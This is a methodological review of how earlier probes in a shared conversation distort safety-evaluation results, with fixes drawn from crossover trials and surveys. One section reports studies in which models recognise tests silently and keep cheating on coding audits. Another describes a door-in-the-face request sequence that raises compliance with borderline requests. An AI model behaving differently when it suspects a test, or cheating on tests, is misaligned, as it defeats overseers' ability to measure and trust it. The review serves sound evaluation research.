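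With 20 probes, each one comes early in a fifth of the conversations, and its measured rate is 14%. With ten probes, the measured rate is 18%. Longer conversations usually increase the error from this and other effects that depend on having seen earlier probes. If all the probes are in one prompt, the effect is present at every position.

Recognition can also distort contrasts between probes. If recognition cuts every rate to a third, a second probe with a fresh-context rate of 15% falls to 5%. In the 20-probe conversation, the measured rates for the two probes are 14% and 7%, so a true contrast of 15 points is measured as 7.

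If a single probe reveals the test, putting it last would keep it from affecting the others, whereas shuffling would put it before each of them half the time. An evaluator could identify artificial-looking probes with the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), where two judge models rated each probe from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to come from a test. But a set of probes may look like a test even if each one looks natural, and ratings of single probes can't detect this.

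### Newer evidence on evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Salecha and colleagues measured whether a model could identify the source of the questions, which is slightly different. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores the two separately, because a model may notice that a question resembles an exam without concluding that anyone is testing it. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and may behave the same even when it does say so.

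According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), frontier models can distinguish test transcripts from real ones substantially better than chance. They don't necessarily say when they recognise a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge checked the written reasoning of 15 models for signs that they were treating the interaction as an evaluation. For 11 of the models, the judge found such signs in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition.

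Studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, and another in which saying so made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions.

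Making tests more realistic has also had less effect on behaviour than on awareness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that revised scenarios and a realism check on each auditor turn reduced stated awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Most of the models tested still misbehaved about as often as before. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), more realistic coding audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tests. But even the improved audits fooled a judge model in only 33% of comparisons with real transcripts, so Sonnet may still have recognised many of them.

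These newer studies report awareness for whole transcripts, for experimental conditions or for individual probes. Of the experiments described here, only Salecha and colleagues measured how recognition grows with the number of items, and they used personality items in a single prompt with models that are now old. The claim that recognition also builds up over successive safety probes is an inference. Newer models may need fewer clues, but mixed safety probes have less in common than personality items do, so the figure of five items may not carry over.

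*A Calibrated Instrument* tested Qwen3.5-9B on safety probes after 100 exchanges of medical advice, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's refusals and its answers about self-interest and human oversight changed little or not at all when all of the advice was harmful instead of correct. For refusals, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. Both versions contained 100 exchanges, so comparing them can't reveal a shift that any long history would cause.

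A fresh context removes clues from other probes, but a single probe can still look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models single harmful requests written by real users, the models' reasoning treated about 1% of the requests as evaluations.

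## Experiments on requests a model may refuse

Many safety evaluations measure how often a model refuses. The most direct evidence on how carryover affects refusals comes from a recent experiment that compares the refusal rate in a fresh context with the rates after several kinds of earlier exchange.

### A smaller request after a larger one

The experiment adapts the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone refuses a large request and then receives a smaller one. In the original field study, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller one. A direct replication in 2021 found similar rates, but the effect is small across the wider literature. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012),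 a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and verbal agreement, and no significant effect on what people did.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (This is a different Jordan from the one who co-wrote the survey study with Ollerenshaw and Trexler.) Each of the 60 test requests asks for one critical opinion about a type of real institution. Each also has a larger version, which asks the model to rank every such institution and present the ranking as fact. The models received the smaller request ten times in each of four situations:

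- alone, in a fresh context
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
- after the larger version of a different request, on another topic
- after its own larger version

The model wrote its own reply to the first message. Two judge models from other companies then scored the final answer without seeing the earlier turns, and an answer counted as compliance only if both judges classified it that way. Each figure below is the compliance rate over 600 conversations.

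| Model | Alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated larger request | After its own larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
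| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The unrelated-request column comes from a second run, in which the rates for the smaller request alone were within about two points of those shown.

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. The larger version of the same request raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change was not statistically significant in the other two models.

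A position effect alone can't explain these differences, because the smaller request was the second message in all three later columns. Opus 5 complied with it 10.8%, 44.0% or 65.8% of the time, depending on the first message.

*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) finds that the door-in-the-face technique gets more verbal agreement from people when fewer of them would have agreed to the smaller request anyway. The starting rate doesn't explain why the models differed, since Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 started from almost the same rate and moved in opposite directions.

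Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with its previous reply. A model that has declined to present a ranking as fact can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself. Jordan infers this from the models' behaviour, and it doesn't by itself explain why the models differ. None of the 5,400 final replies that followed a larger version of the same request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that models became more guarded because they had spotted the technique, although a model may recognise it without saying so.

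"After its own refusal" describes the last column only roughly for Opus 5, which fully refused the larger request in 57.5% of conversations. In the rest, it often gave part or all of the ranking, and then complied with the smaller request at least 97% of the time. After a full refusal, it complied 42.3% of the time. For the same requests, compliance is still 27 or 34 points higher after a full refusal than without one, depending on how the conversations are weighted. The 65.8% figure is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know how a shared context changes a measured rate, because a shared context contains whatever the model actually replied.

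### What balancing the order does to these rates

Suppose an evaluator puts the smaller request and its larger version in one conversation and uses each order half the time. The counterbalanced compliance rate for the smaller request is then the average of the first and last columns, which is 47.6% for Opus 5 and 21.8% for Haiku 4.5. The evaluator would report a 26-point gap between two models that comply equally often in fresh contexts.

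The gap also depends on which other probe shares the conversation:

| Other probe in the conversation | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh context) | 29.3% | 29.8% | less than 1 point |
| A harmless question | 20.1% | 15.1% | 5 points |
| An unrelated larger request | 35.6% | 15.6% | 20 points |
| The request's own larger version | 47.6% | 21.8% | 26 points |

Poulton warned about this problem in experiments on people. Here, replacing the harmless question with a larger version of the same request makes the gap five times as large.

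Sharing a context can also reverse how models rank. In fresh contexts, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied more often than Opus 4.5 (24.7% against 6.5%). When rates were averaged over both positions, with the larger version as the other probe, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often (13.2% against 19.4%). In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 sol's lead over Opus 5 shrank from 29.5 percentage points to 3.5.

### How unequal the carryover is

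Counterbalancing could still correctly measure the difference between one model's rates on the smaller and larger requests, provided that each request shifts the other's rate by the same amount. Jordan always asked the smaller request last, so the experiment doesn't show how the larger request's rate changes when it comes second, or how much the two shifts differ.

For three of the models, however, the two shifts can't be equal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at least 86% of the larger requests when they came first, so its fresh-context compliance with them was at most 14%. Its compliance with the smaller requests fell by 23 points when they came second, and a rate of 14% can't fall that far. The counterbalanced contrast must therefore be at least 4.5 points too small. If the model never complied with a larger request in either position, counterbalancing would shrink the contrast from 24.7 points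 to 13.2. The same reasoning rules out equal shifts for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol, though by narrower margins. Shifts that are unequal in percentage points could still be equal in log-odds.

An experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2026), cited by Jordan, provides some indirect evidence about the reverse order. Starting the conversation with a smaller request and a scripted reply that complied with it raised the share of larger requests that the models did not refuse by 33 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 16 for Haiku 4.5. If Haiku 4.5 behaved the same way on Jordan's requests, its two shifts would be about −16 and +16 points, and the counterbalanced contrast would be wrong by 16 points. This only illustrates how large the error could be, because the two experiments used very different requests and scoring, and a scripted reply isn't the model's own.

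The shift also varied a lot between requests, which an average over all 60 would hide. For Opus 5, the effect of asking the larger version first had a standard deviation of 31 points across requests, after allowing for chance variation between repetitions. An evaluator might pick two of the smaller requests at random, measure each one both alone and after its larger version, and compare the two averages. The error in that comparison would be half the difference between the two shifts, so its standard deviation would be about 22 points.

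### Other requests and other models

All 60 requests were in English and of the same kind, so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to other probes. Eight of the nine models ran under names that don't fix a particular version, so their figures describe those services in August 2026, and a later test under the same name could reach a different model.

Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four fresh contexts. This selection doesn't explain Opus 5's gain, because Jordan measured the fresh-context rate again afterwards, and because Gemini 3.1 Pro started at a similar rate and moved in the opposite direction. But the selection does favour requests near the boundary of what Opus 5 will answer, where an earlier exchange can more easily change the result. In Temkit's judging experiment, shifts were also larger on items the model was unsure about.

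Many safety probes are further from the boundary between refusing and answering. Jordan took requests that six models had refused in public benchmarks and repeated each one four times in fresh contexts. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% received a mixture of refusals and answers. In a smaller test with Haiku 4.5, results for requests outside this group barely changed when a larger request came first, falling by 4.0 points in one category and 0.7 in another.

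Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, report a similarly small change for clearly harmful requests. They measured an internal signal associated with refusal in Llama-3.1, a small open-weight model. A harmless question on the same topic reduced the share of 200 harmful requests that triggered the signal from 93.0% to 89.5%. This share isn't a refusal rate, but the result fits the idea that carryover matters less when a model's response is settled. An average over many settled probes may therefore shift only slightly even when a few borderline probes change a lot.

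The direction of the shift can differ even between sets of borderline requests. Jordan repeated the four conditions with the benchmark requests that had received mixed responses. No model became significantly more likely to comply after a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points (95% CI: −33.3 to +6.7). The harmless question no longer lowered compliance overall. An unrelated refusal had raised Opus 5's compliance by 17 points on the opinion requests, but the benchmark figures imply a fall of 17 points.

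The Opus 5 benchmark result comes from only 30 requests with one conversation per condition, so these estimates are imprecise. They are still a good reason not to measure carryover on one set of probes and subtract it from the results on another.

One likely cause is the type of output requested. Most of the benchmark refusals were of requests for something the user could act on, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan rewrote 265 of these as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on every attempt. In a separate test on six models, asking for the larger version first raised compliance by 20.5 points when the smaller request sought an opinion or explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when it sought something the user could act on.

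If an evaluation contained one probe of each kind and these shifts applied, the counterbalanced contrast between the two probes would be wrong by 16 points. The increase for opinions and explanations is uncertain, though, because it was 6.4 points and not statistically significant when Jordan pooled 39 such cases from five models.

### Whether one refusal leads to another

In a longer conversation, several refusals in a row are easy to mistake for carryover. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) put questions from two refusal benchmarks to three open-weight models. One version followed each question with the most similar one remaining, and the other used a random order. The table shows how often the models refused, depending on whether they had refused the previous question.

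| Benchmark and order | Refused after a refusal | Refused after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, similar questions together | 90% | 33% |
| SORRY-Bench, random order | 75% | 66% |
| Do-Not-Answer, similar questions together | 89% | 30% |
| Do-Not-Answer, random order | 68% | 65% |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover is strong in conversations on one topic and largely disappears when the topics are mixed. But similar questions tend to receive similar responses even when each is asked in a fresh context. If a model refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about gossip, grouping the questions by topic will produce long runs of refusals even if there is no carryover.

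One test with Llama-3.1-8B partly addresses this by comparing responses to the same question after different previous responses. The model was 17 points more likely to refuse a SORRY-Bench question after refusing the previous question than after answering it, and 5 points more likely for Do-Not-Answer. These differences are much smaller than the 57 and 59 points in the table. The table averages three models and this test used only one, but the comparison suggests that similarity between neighbouring questions accounts for much of the apparent persistence.

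Random order didn't remove the influence of the conversation either. When a question appeared in more than one random-order conversation, Llama sometimes refused it in one and answered it in another. This happened with 7.7% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 17.4% of the repeated Do-Not-Answer questions, compared with 9.7% and 16.4% when similar questions were grouped together. Llama was set to choose its most likely output at every step, so chance should explain little of these changes.

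In the random orders, earlier turns still changed some responses, even though one refusal barely predicted the next. An evaluator who checked only whether refusals predicted each other might conclude that shuffling had solved the problem. The experiment can't show how far the average refusal rate was from its fresh-context level, because every conversation opened with an example of a refusal.

### Twenty requests in one scenario

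In some tests, the earlier turns also contain information the model needs. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (*Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025) studied refusals of harmless requests with MS-XSB, a benchmark of 30 scenarios with 20 requests each. A request may sound dangerous alone but be harmless in its scenario, for example when a language student wants a sentence translated. They scored four models by hand, with and without the earlier turns in the context.

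With the earlier turns included, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the first five requests in each scenario and 56% of all 20. Because the second figure includes the first five requests, the rate for the last 15 was lower still, at about 51%. These figures compare different parts of the same conversations rather than conversations with and without context.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that drift from what the scenario requires and then mislead the model at later turns. This is plausible, but the requests were numbered from 1 to 20 and the paper reports no other order, so the later ones may have been harder. How the researchers built the context could also have contributed. They described the scenario only with the first request, and each later prompt contained just the new request and up to four of the model's latest responses. By the sixth request, even the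 response to the first had dropped out, and the model had to infer the scenario from its four latest responses.

Removing the earlier turns generally lowered full compliance further. For three of the models, the full refusal rate stayed similar or fell slightly, so partial refusals accounted for most of the drop. DeepSeek-Coder's full refusal rate rose sharply without the earlier turns, in some comparisons by more than 40 percentage points.

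Without the earlier turns, the model loses clues that a request is harmless, so the shared-context and fresh-context conditions test different things. The difference between their results doesn't show that a shared context measures refusal more accurately in general. An evaluator who wants a fresh-context rate for MS-XSB should include the full scenario description with each request.

To help explain the decline, an evaluator could vary the order of the 20 requests with a Latin square and keep the scenario's description in the context throughout. If compliance still fell in later turns, the difficulty of the requests could not be the reason.

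## How to check whether carryover is symmetric

Carryover has been unequal in surveys, judging tasks and refusals often enough that evaluators who rely on counterbalancing need evidence that it is symmetric for their particular probes. Trial statisticians first looked for such evidence in the data from crossover trials themselves.

### Testing for a gap first

With two probes, first answers and second answers each give an estimate of the contrast. Only the estimate from second answers contains carryover, so the difference between the two is an estimate of the carryover gap. In the Clinton and Gore poll, for example, Gore's lead was 18 points in first answers and 3 in second answers, so the estimated gap is 15 points.

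In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure based on this comparison. The analyst first tests whether the gap differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, the analyst pools the answers from both periods; otherwise, the analyst uses only the first period. As Koner explains, differences between patients make the gap test weak, so Grizzle recommended running it at the 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%.

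In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that this procedure produces too many false positives even when the true gap is zero. Suppose two treatments are equally good and nothing carries over, but by chance the first period shows a large difference between them. The second period probably won't show the same difference, so the gap test is likely to be significant. The analyst then concludes that there was carryover, discards the second period, and reports the chance result from the first. Freeman found that the error rate is much higher when there is a real gap. Larger samples don't help, because the same problem then occurs at smaller gaps. He concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

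Koner describes a correction that Stephen Senn proposed in 1996. When the gap test is significant at 10%, the analyst tests the first period at a tenth of the usual level, or 0.5% instead of 5%. This controls false positives but makes real effects hard to find. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that researchers were still using the uncorrected procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

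A longer trial has the same problem. In the four-period trials that Kabaila and Vicendese studied, differences between patients don't interfere with estimating the gap. But when an analyst first tests for a gap at the 10% level, the resulting 95% confidence interval could contain the true effect as little as 47% of the time, whatever the sample size.

In the survey experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", Liu and Zhang found that the gap test was weaker than the test of the wording effect. Using only first answers, the wording test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points, while the gap test had the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.34 points.

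They then created an artificial gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. Their formula implies that this shrinks the pooled wording effect by more than a third, from −0.278 to about −0.178. The test still found no significant gap, so an analyst following the procedure would have pooled the data. Their figures imply that the gap would have been just significant at Grizzle's 10% level, but testing at that level would also have raised more false alarms.

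In simulations based on the same experiment, the procedure's 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when there was no gap and 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points. Coverage recovers with very large samples, but only because the test then reliably finds the gap and the analyst stops pooling. Liu and Zhang point out that a study large enough for a trustworthy gap test can usually detect the effect from first answers alone, so it doesn't need the second answers.

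The gap test works somewhat better with a language model, because separate conversations with one model don't differ from one another the way people do. If a model's two answers are independent and equally variable, detecting a gap takes about twice as many conversations as detecting a contrast of the same size from first answers. In the "welfare" experiment, it takes about three times as many respondents. An evaluator can also run thousands of conversations. But Freeman's objection still applies, and the test can't show whether the levels are right, because the gap is zero even when both shifts are 30 points.

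### Asking how large a gap would change the conclusion

Liu and Zhang recommend a sensitivity analysis instead of a test. The analyst assumes a gap of a certain size between the two carryover effects, subtracts half of it from the pooled contrast, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. A gap twice the measured contrast, in the same direction, reduces the corrected contrast to zero, and a larger one reverses its sign.

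As the gap grows, a result loses statistical significance before it reaches zero. If t is the pooled contrast divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that removes significance at the 5% level is 2(1 − 1.96/|t|) times the contrast, or 1.35 times when t is 6. In the eight papers Liu and Zhang reviewed, this threshold averaged 1.17 and the estimated gaps averaged 0.35, so Liu and Zhang consider the direction of most such findings safe.

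Evaluators shouldn't use the 0.35 figure from human surveys. In half of the 18 question pairs Kang tested on a small Qwen model, the carryover gap was at least 50 points. With a 50-point gap, a counterbalanced contrast would have to exceed 25 points to keep its sign after correction.

Suppose an evaluator measures a contrast of 10 points between the question about a hidden mistake and the lock-picking request, and considers gaps of up to 40 points plausible in either direction. The true contrast could be anywhere from −10 to 30 points. That range is not very useful, and the only way to narrow it is to learn more about the gap.

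The same method can be used to estimate a probe's fresh-context rate. With two probes run in both orders, this is the measured rate minus half the shift for that probe. If the measured rate is 25% and the shift could be 20 points either way, the fresh-context rate lies between 15% and 35%. With ten probes per conversation, the measured rate could include nearly the whole shift, so the range would be almost twice as wide.

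### The quantum question equality

Psychologists have found a regularity in order effects, called the quantum question equality, that looks like a ready-made check. Under this equality, respondents who are asked two yes-or-no questions answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other equally often in both orders, even if the rate of "yes" answers to each question changes.

The name comes from a theory of judgement that predicts the equality using rules of probability from quantum physics. The theory doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer. An evaluator can check the equality by counting answers.

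Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested whether the answers to two questions disagree equally often in both orders in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They used 72 datasets, 70 of them from national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the two answers disagreed 22.1% of the time in one order and 22.5% in the other.

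The equality requires any rise in "yes to A, no to B" to come with an equal fall in "no to A, yes to B". Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plotted these two changes against each other for the 70 surveys, and the points lay around the predicted line, with a correlation of −0.82. That is impressive for a prediction with no adjustable parameters, but each survey is a fairly loose test. If 500 people see each order and about 22% answer the two questions differently, sampling error alone can make that percentage differ by about five points between orders.

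*Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) reanalyzed 73 question pairs and examined six of them more closely. The data were compatible with the equality in five of the six. The other pair had a p-value of 0.008, which is unremarkable because 73 tests have about an even chance of producing at least one value below 0.01.

The theory assumes that only answering the first question changes the context for the second. In the known exceptions to the equality, something else changed the context too. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) discusses one exception, a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson in which respondents also received background information about each player. According to Inside Science, the equality also failed in a survey with a third question between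 the two. So there is little reason to expect the equality to hold between the first and last probes of a ten-probe conversation.

### Why passing this check doesn't establish symmetry

The equality and the symmetry assumption are different conditions. The chance of disagreement is the rate for A plus the rate for B, minus twice the chance that both answers are "yes". Setting it equal in the two orders gives

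c(AB) − c(BA) = 2(y₁ − y₂)

where y₁ is the chance of two "yes" answers when A comes first and y₂ is the same chance when B comes first. The left side is the carryover gap, up to its sign. The equality therefore allows a gap of any size, provided that the chance of a double "yes" differs between the orders by half as much.

Kang proves that simple repetition satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose the fresh-context rates are 20% for the lock-picking request and 50% for the question about the mistake, and the model repeats its first "yes" or "no" in 40% of conversations, regardless of which probe comes second. The two answers disagree 30% of the time in both orders. But the counterbalanced rates are 26% and 44%, so the contrast is 18 points instead of 30.

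Kang's audit of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 contains a more extreme case. In one pair, the model said "yes" to question A 39% of the time when it came first, then always gave the same answer to B. When B came first, the model always said "no" to both questions. Disagreement was therefore 0% in both orders, and the pair passed. Moving from first to second place lowered the "yes" rate for A by 39 points and raised the rate for B by 39. Counterbalancing gives about 19% for each question, a contrast of zero, while the true contrast is 39 points.

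A pair can also fail the check even when counterbalancing works. In the pair with nearly equal shifts of 48 and 50 points, the counterbalanced contrast was almost exactly right, but disagreement differed by 98 points between the orders.

Kang counted a pair as passing if disagreement differed by no more than two points. Comparing that verdict with the error in the contrast, which follows from Kang's published shifts, gives this table for all 18 pairs:

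| | Contrast wrong by less than 3 points | Contrast wrong by 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the equality | 3 | 2 |
| Failed the equality | 4 | 9 |

The three pairs in the top left passed because order barely affected them. Passing is slightly encouraging, but an evaluator couldn't rely on it, because two of the five pairs that passed had large errors.

The model's answers also varied too little for the equality to be much use in explaining why order mattered. Kang called a pair saturated if the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer at most of the points measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated, as were seven of the eight that Kang repeated with the model playing a survey respondent. A survey of people includes many different views, whereas one model under one prompt may have almost no variation to analyse. Many safety probes would have the same problem,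 because a model refuses them nearly always or nearly never.

Averaging can also hide failures of the equality. For most pairs, Kang averaged the difference in disagreement over the two ways of labelling the options, so failures in opposite directions partly cancel. For one pair, the differences were −56 and +92 points, but the average was only 18.

### Reporting each order separately

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* shows that this cancellation can be complete. The researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, and swapped the option labels in half of the 40 trials per dilemma. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 trials, so it chose each option exactly half the time. Its score of 0.50 was the same as that of a model with no preference between the options.

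Opus gave the same majority letter under both labellings on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would do this by chance on about a third of the dilemmas. The researchers therefore advise reporting the share of matching letters next to the average, comparing that share with the chance level, and not interpreting a score near 0.50 until letter bias has been ruled out.

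The experiment swapped answer labels rather than probes, but averaging over probe orders can mislead in the same way. A counterbalanced rate of 10% could mean that a model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time in either position, or that it never does when the probe comes first and does 20% of the time when it comes second. In the second case, the model fails only after a particular kind of conversation, and a developer would want to know that and might be able to fix it.

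An evaluator can show whether carryover is symmetric by publishing each probe's rate by position and, where there are enough data, by the probe before it. Rates from these smaller groups are noisier. With 40 trials, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 16 points either way, and with 20 it is about 22, so evaluators need to plan the sample size around detecting differences between orders.

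The settings also affect the result. When the researchers moved Opus from a subscription command-line tool to Anthropic's programming interface, the share of dilemmas with matching letters fell from 61% to 39%. With reasoning enabled, it fell to 22%. A carryover check therefore needs the same system prompt, access route and reasoning settings as the evaluation it is meant to support.

### Adding a fresh-context arm

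All of these checks are attempts to infer carryover from answers within a sequence. An evaluator testing a model can instead add fresh contexts to the experiment and measure the baseline. Ho and Min point out that a counterbalanced study of people never observes this baseline.

For two probes, the design has four arms:

- A alone
- B alone
- A, then B
- B, then A

With these arms, the evaluator can measure both shifts and the gap between them, and so can check levels as well as contrasts. Temkit's judging experiment and Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment both included fresh-context arms, so their results show shifts that a comparison of orders would miss.

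The first answers in the two longer arms should match the answers from the arms with one probe. If they don't, something other than an earlier probe differs, such as an instruction that announces several questions or an update to the model between runs. Interleaving runs from the four arms protects the comparison against model updates.

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for rates near 50%, using only the second answers from the longer arms. The last column gives the margin for half the gap, which is the error in a counterbalanced contrast.

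| Conversations per arm | Total conversations | Margin on each shift | Margin on the error in the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | ±14 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | ±7 points | ±5 points |
| 1,600 | 6,400 | ±3.5 points | ±2.5 points |

The rarer a behaviour is, the more conversations it takes to measure it with the same relative precision. Suppose a harmful answer appears in 1% of fresh contexts and an earlier probe quadruples its odds. The rate rises to 3.9%, and having an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires roughly 450 conversations per arm.

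To conclude that carryover is symmetric, the evaluator should choose an acceptable error beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With 100 conversations per arm, the contrast could still be wrong by 10 points even if the estimated gap is zero. Treating a non-significant result as proof of symmetry would repeat the mistake in Grizzle's procedure.

Ten probes form 90 ordered pairs, so measuring the shift for each pair is rarely worthwhile. The evaluator can instead compare each probe's average rate in the shared conversations with its rate in a fresh context. The difference is the total error in that probe's shared-context rate. Subtracting one probe's error from another's gives the error in the measured difference between their rates.

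A large evaluation could check a random sample of its probes, but the sample would have to be big. For one of Jordan's models, the shift had a standard deviation of 31 points across requests. With that much variation, estimating the average shift to within five points takes about 150 probes, even if the evaluator measures each one perfectly. It is therefore better to run many probes a few times each than a few probes hundreds of times.

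Once the evaluator has measured the fresh-context rates for this check, they can use those rates directly and no longer need the counterbalanced contrast. Correcting that contrast for the gap adds nothing, because subtracting half the difference between the second-answer and first-answer contrasts from their average gives back the first-answer contrast. The shared conversations are still useful for studying carryover itself, or for judging how far to trust older results collected in a shared context.

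### Swapping one model's history into another's conversation

A fresh-context arm measures the combined effect of the earlier probe and the model's answer to it. To separate the two, an evaluator can keep the probe and change the answer. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The second model's score was then compared with its score when it had written the whole conversation.

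The study used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In the first, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and in the second, it follows instructions that accumulate over three turns. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 differed significantly from the single-model baseline on the first benchmark and 18 on the second. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

On the instruction benchmark, GPT-5 nano's success rate rose the most, by 13 points, when it continued a conversation by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell the most, by almost 8 points, when it continued one by GPT-5 nano. The user's messages were the same in each comparison, so these changes came from the earlier replies.

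In a safety evaluation, the same method could show whether a model becomes more guarded about its mistakes because someone asked about picking a lock or because it refused to help. The evaluator would ask about the model's mistakes in a fresh context, after the model's own reply to the lock-picking request, and after another model's reply to that request. Giving every model the same written history would also keep differences in their earlier replies from affecting comparisons between them, although one model could still be more sensitive to that history than another.

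Khraishi and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to its history varied between benchmarks. They split each change into the average influence of the model that wrote the history and the average susceptibility of the model that continued it, which together explained about 70% of the variation. The correlation between the two benchmarks was about 0.6 for influence but only about 0.2 for susceptibility, so a model that ignores its history on one kind of task may still follow it closely on another.

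## Washout: fresh contexts, filler turns and returning to an earlier point

Measuring carryover takes many extra conversations, so an evaluator may prefer to remove it. Drug trials try to remove carryover with a washout, which relies on the body clearing the drug.

How long a washout must last depends on the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to eliminate half of the drug. About 3% remains after five half-lives, and less than 1% after seven. For studies comparing a generic drug with the original, the *Guide for the Bioequivalence-Module 5* from Lebanon's Ministry of Public Health requires a washout long enough for the drug to fall below the level a laboratory can measure, which normally takes at least five half-lives.

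*Design and rationale for the WARFA trial* describes a comparison of branded and generic warfarin, a blood thinner, in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients couldn't safely stop treatment, so the researchers planned to switch them directly from one version to the other and use only blood tests taken at least three weeks after the switch. Warfarin's half-life is 25 to 60 hours, so at least eight half-lives would have passed by then. A quarter of the trials reviewed in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* had no washout period.

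Waiting does not wash out the effect of an earlier request in a conversation. If an evaluator asks about picking the lock, waits a week and then asks about the hidden mistake, the model receives the same text as it would have after a second. The lock-picking request stays in the input in full until someone deletes it or the software shortens the conversation to fit a length limit.

### What a new conversation doesn't clear

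A new conversation removes any influence that came through the context, but an earlier probe can still reach the model through stored memory, files or a shared environment. Stored memory can affect safety results directly. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) mentions a separate benchmark, PersistBench, for sycophancy caused by stored memories.

Files matter most when the model works as an agent. An agent that refuses a request might leave a note about it in a project folder. If the next probe uses the same folder, the model may read the note even though its conversation is new. The evaluator has to restore the folder, and anything else the agent can change, before each probe.

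Small numerical differences can also remain. A provider's server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. No text passes between the requests, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same prompt can then produce slightly different scores for the next token, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring one.

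Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that changing the batch conditions changed the safety label in 0.51% of cases in three small models. Many of these changes were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scoring software no longer recognised. A manual check of 63 candidates found 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, although only one person did the checking. Across 15 models, automated scoring found rates from zero to 2.39%.

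Even if all the changes in the 0.51% had gone in the same direction, they would have moved a measured rate by only about half a percentage point, while the carryover shifts in Jordan's refusal experiment were often more than 20 points. An evaluator who needs exact repeatability can use software that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 labels changed with the standard software and none changed with the software that does this.

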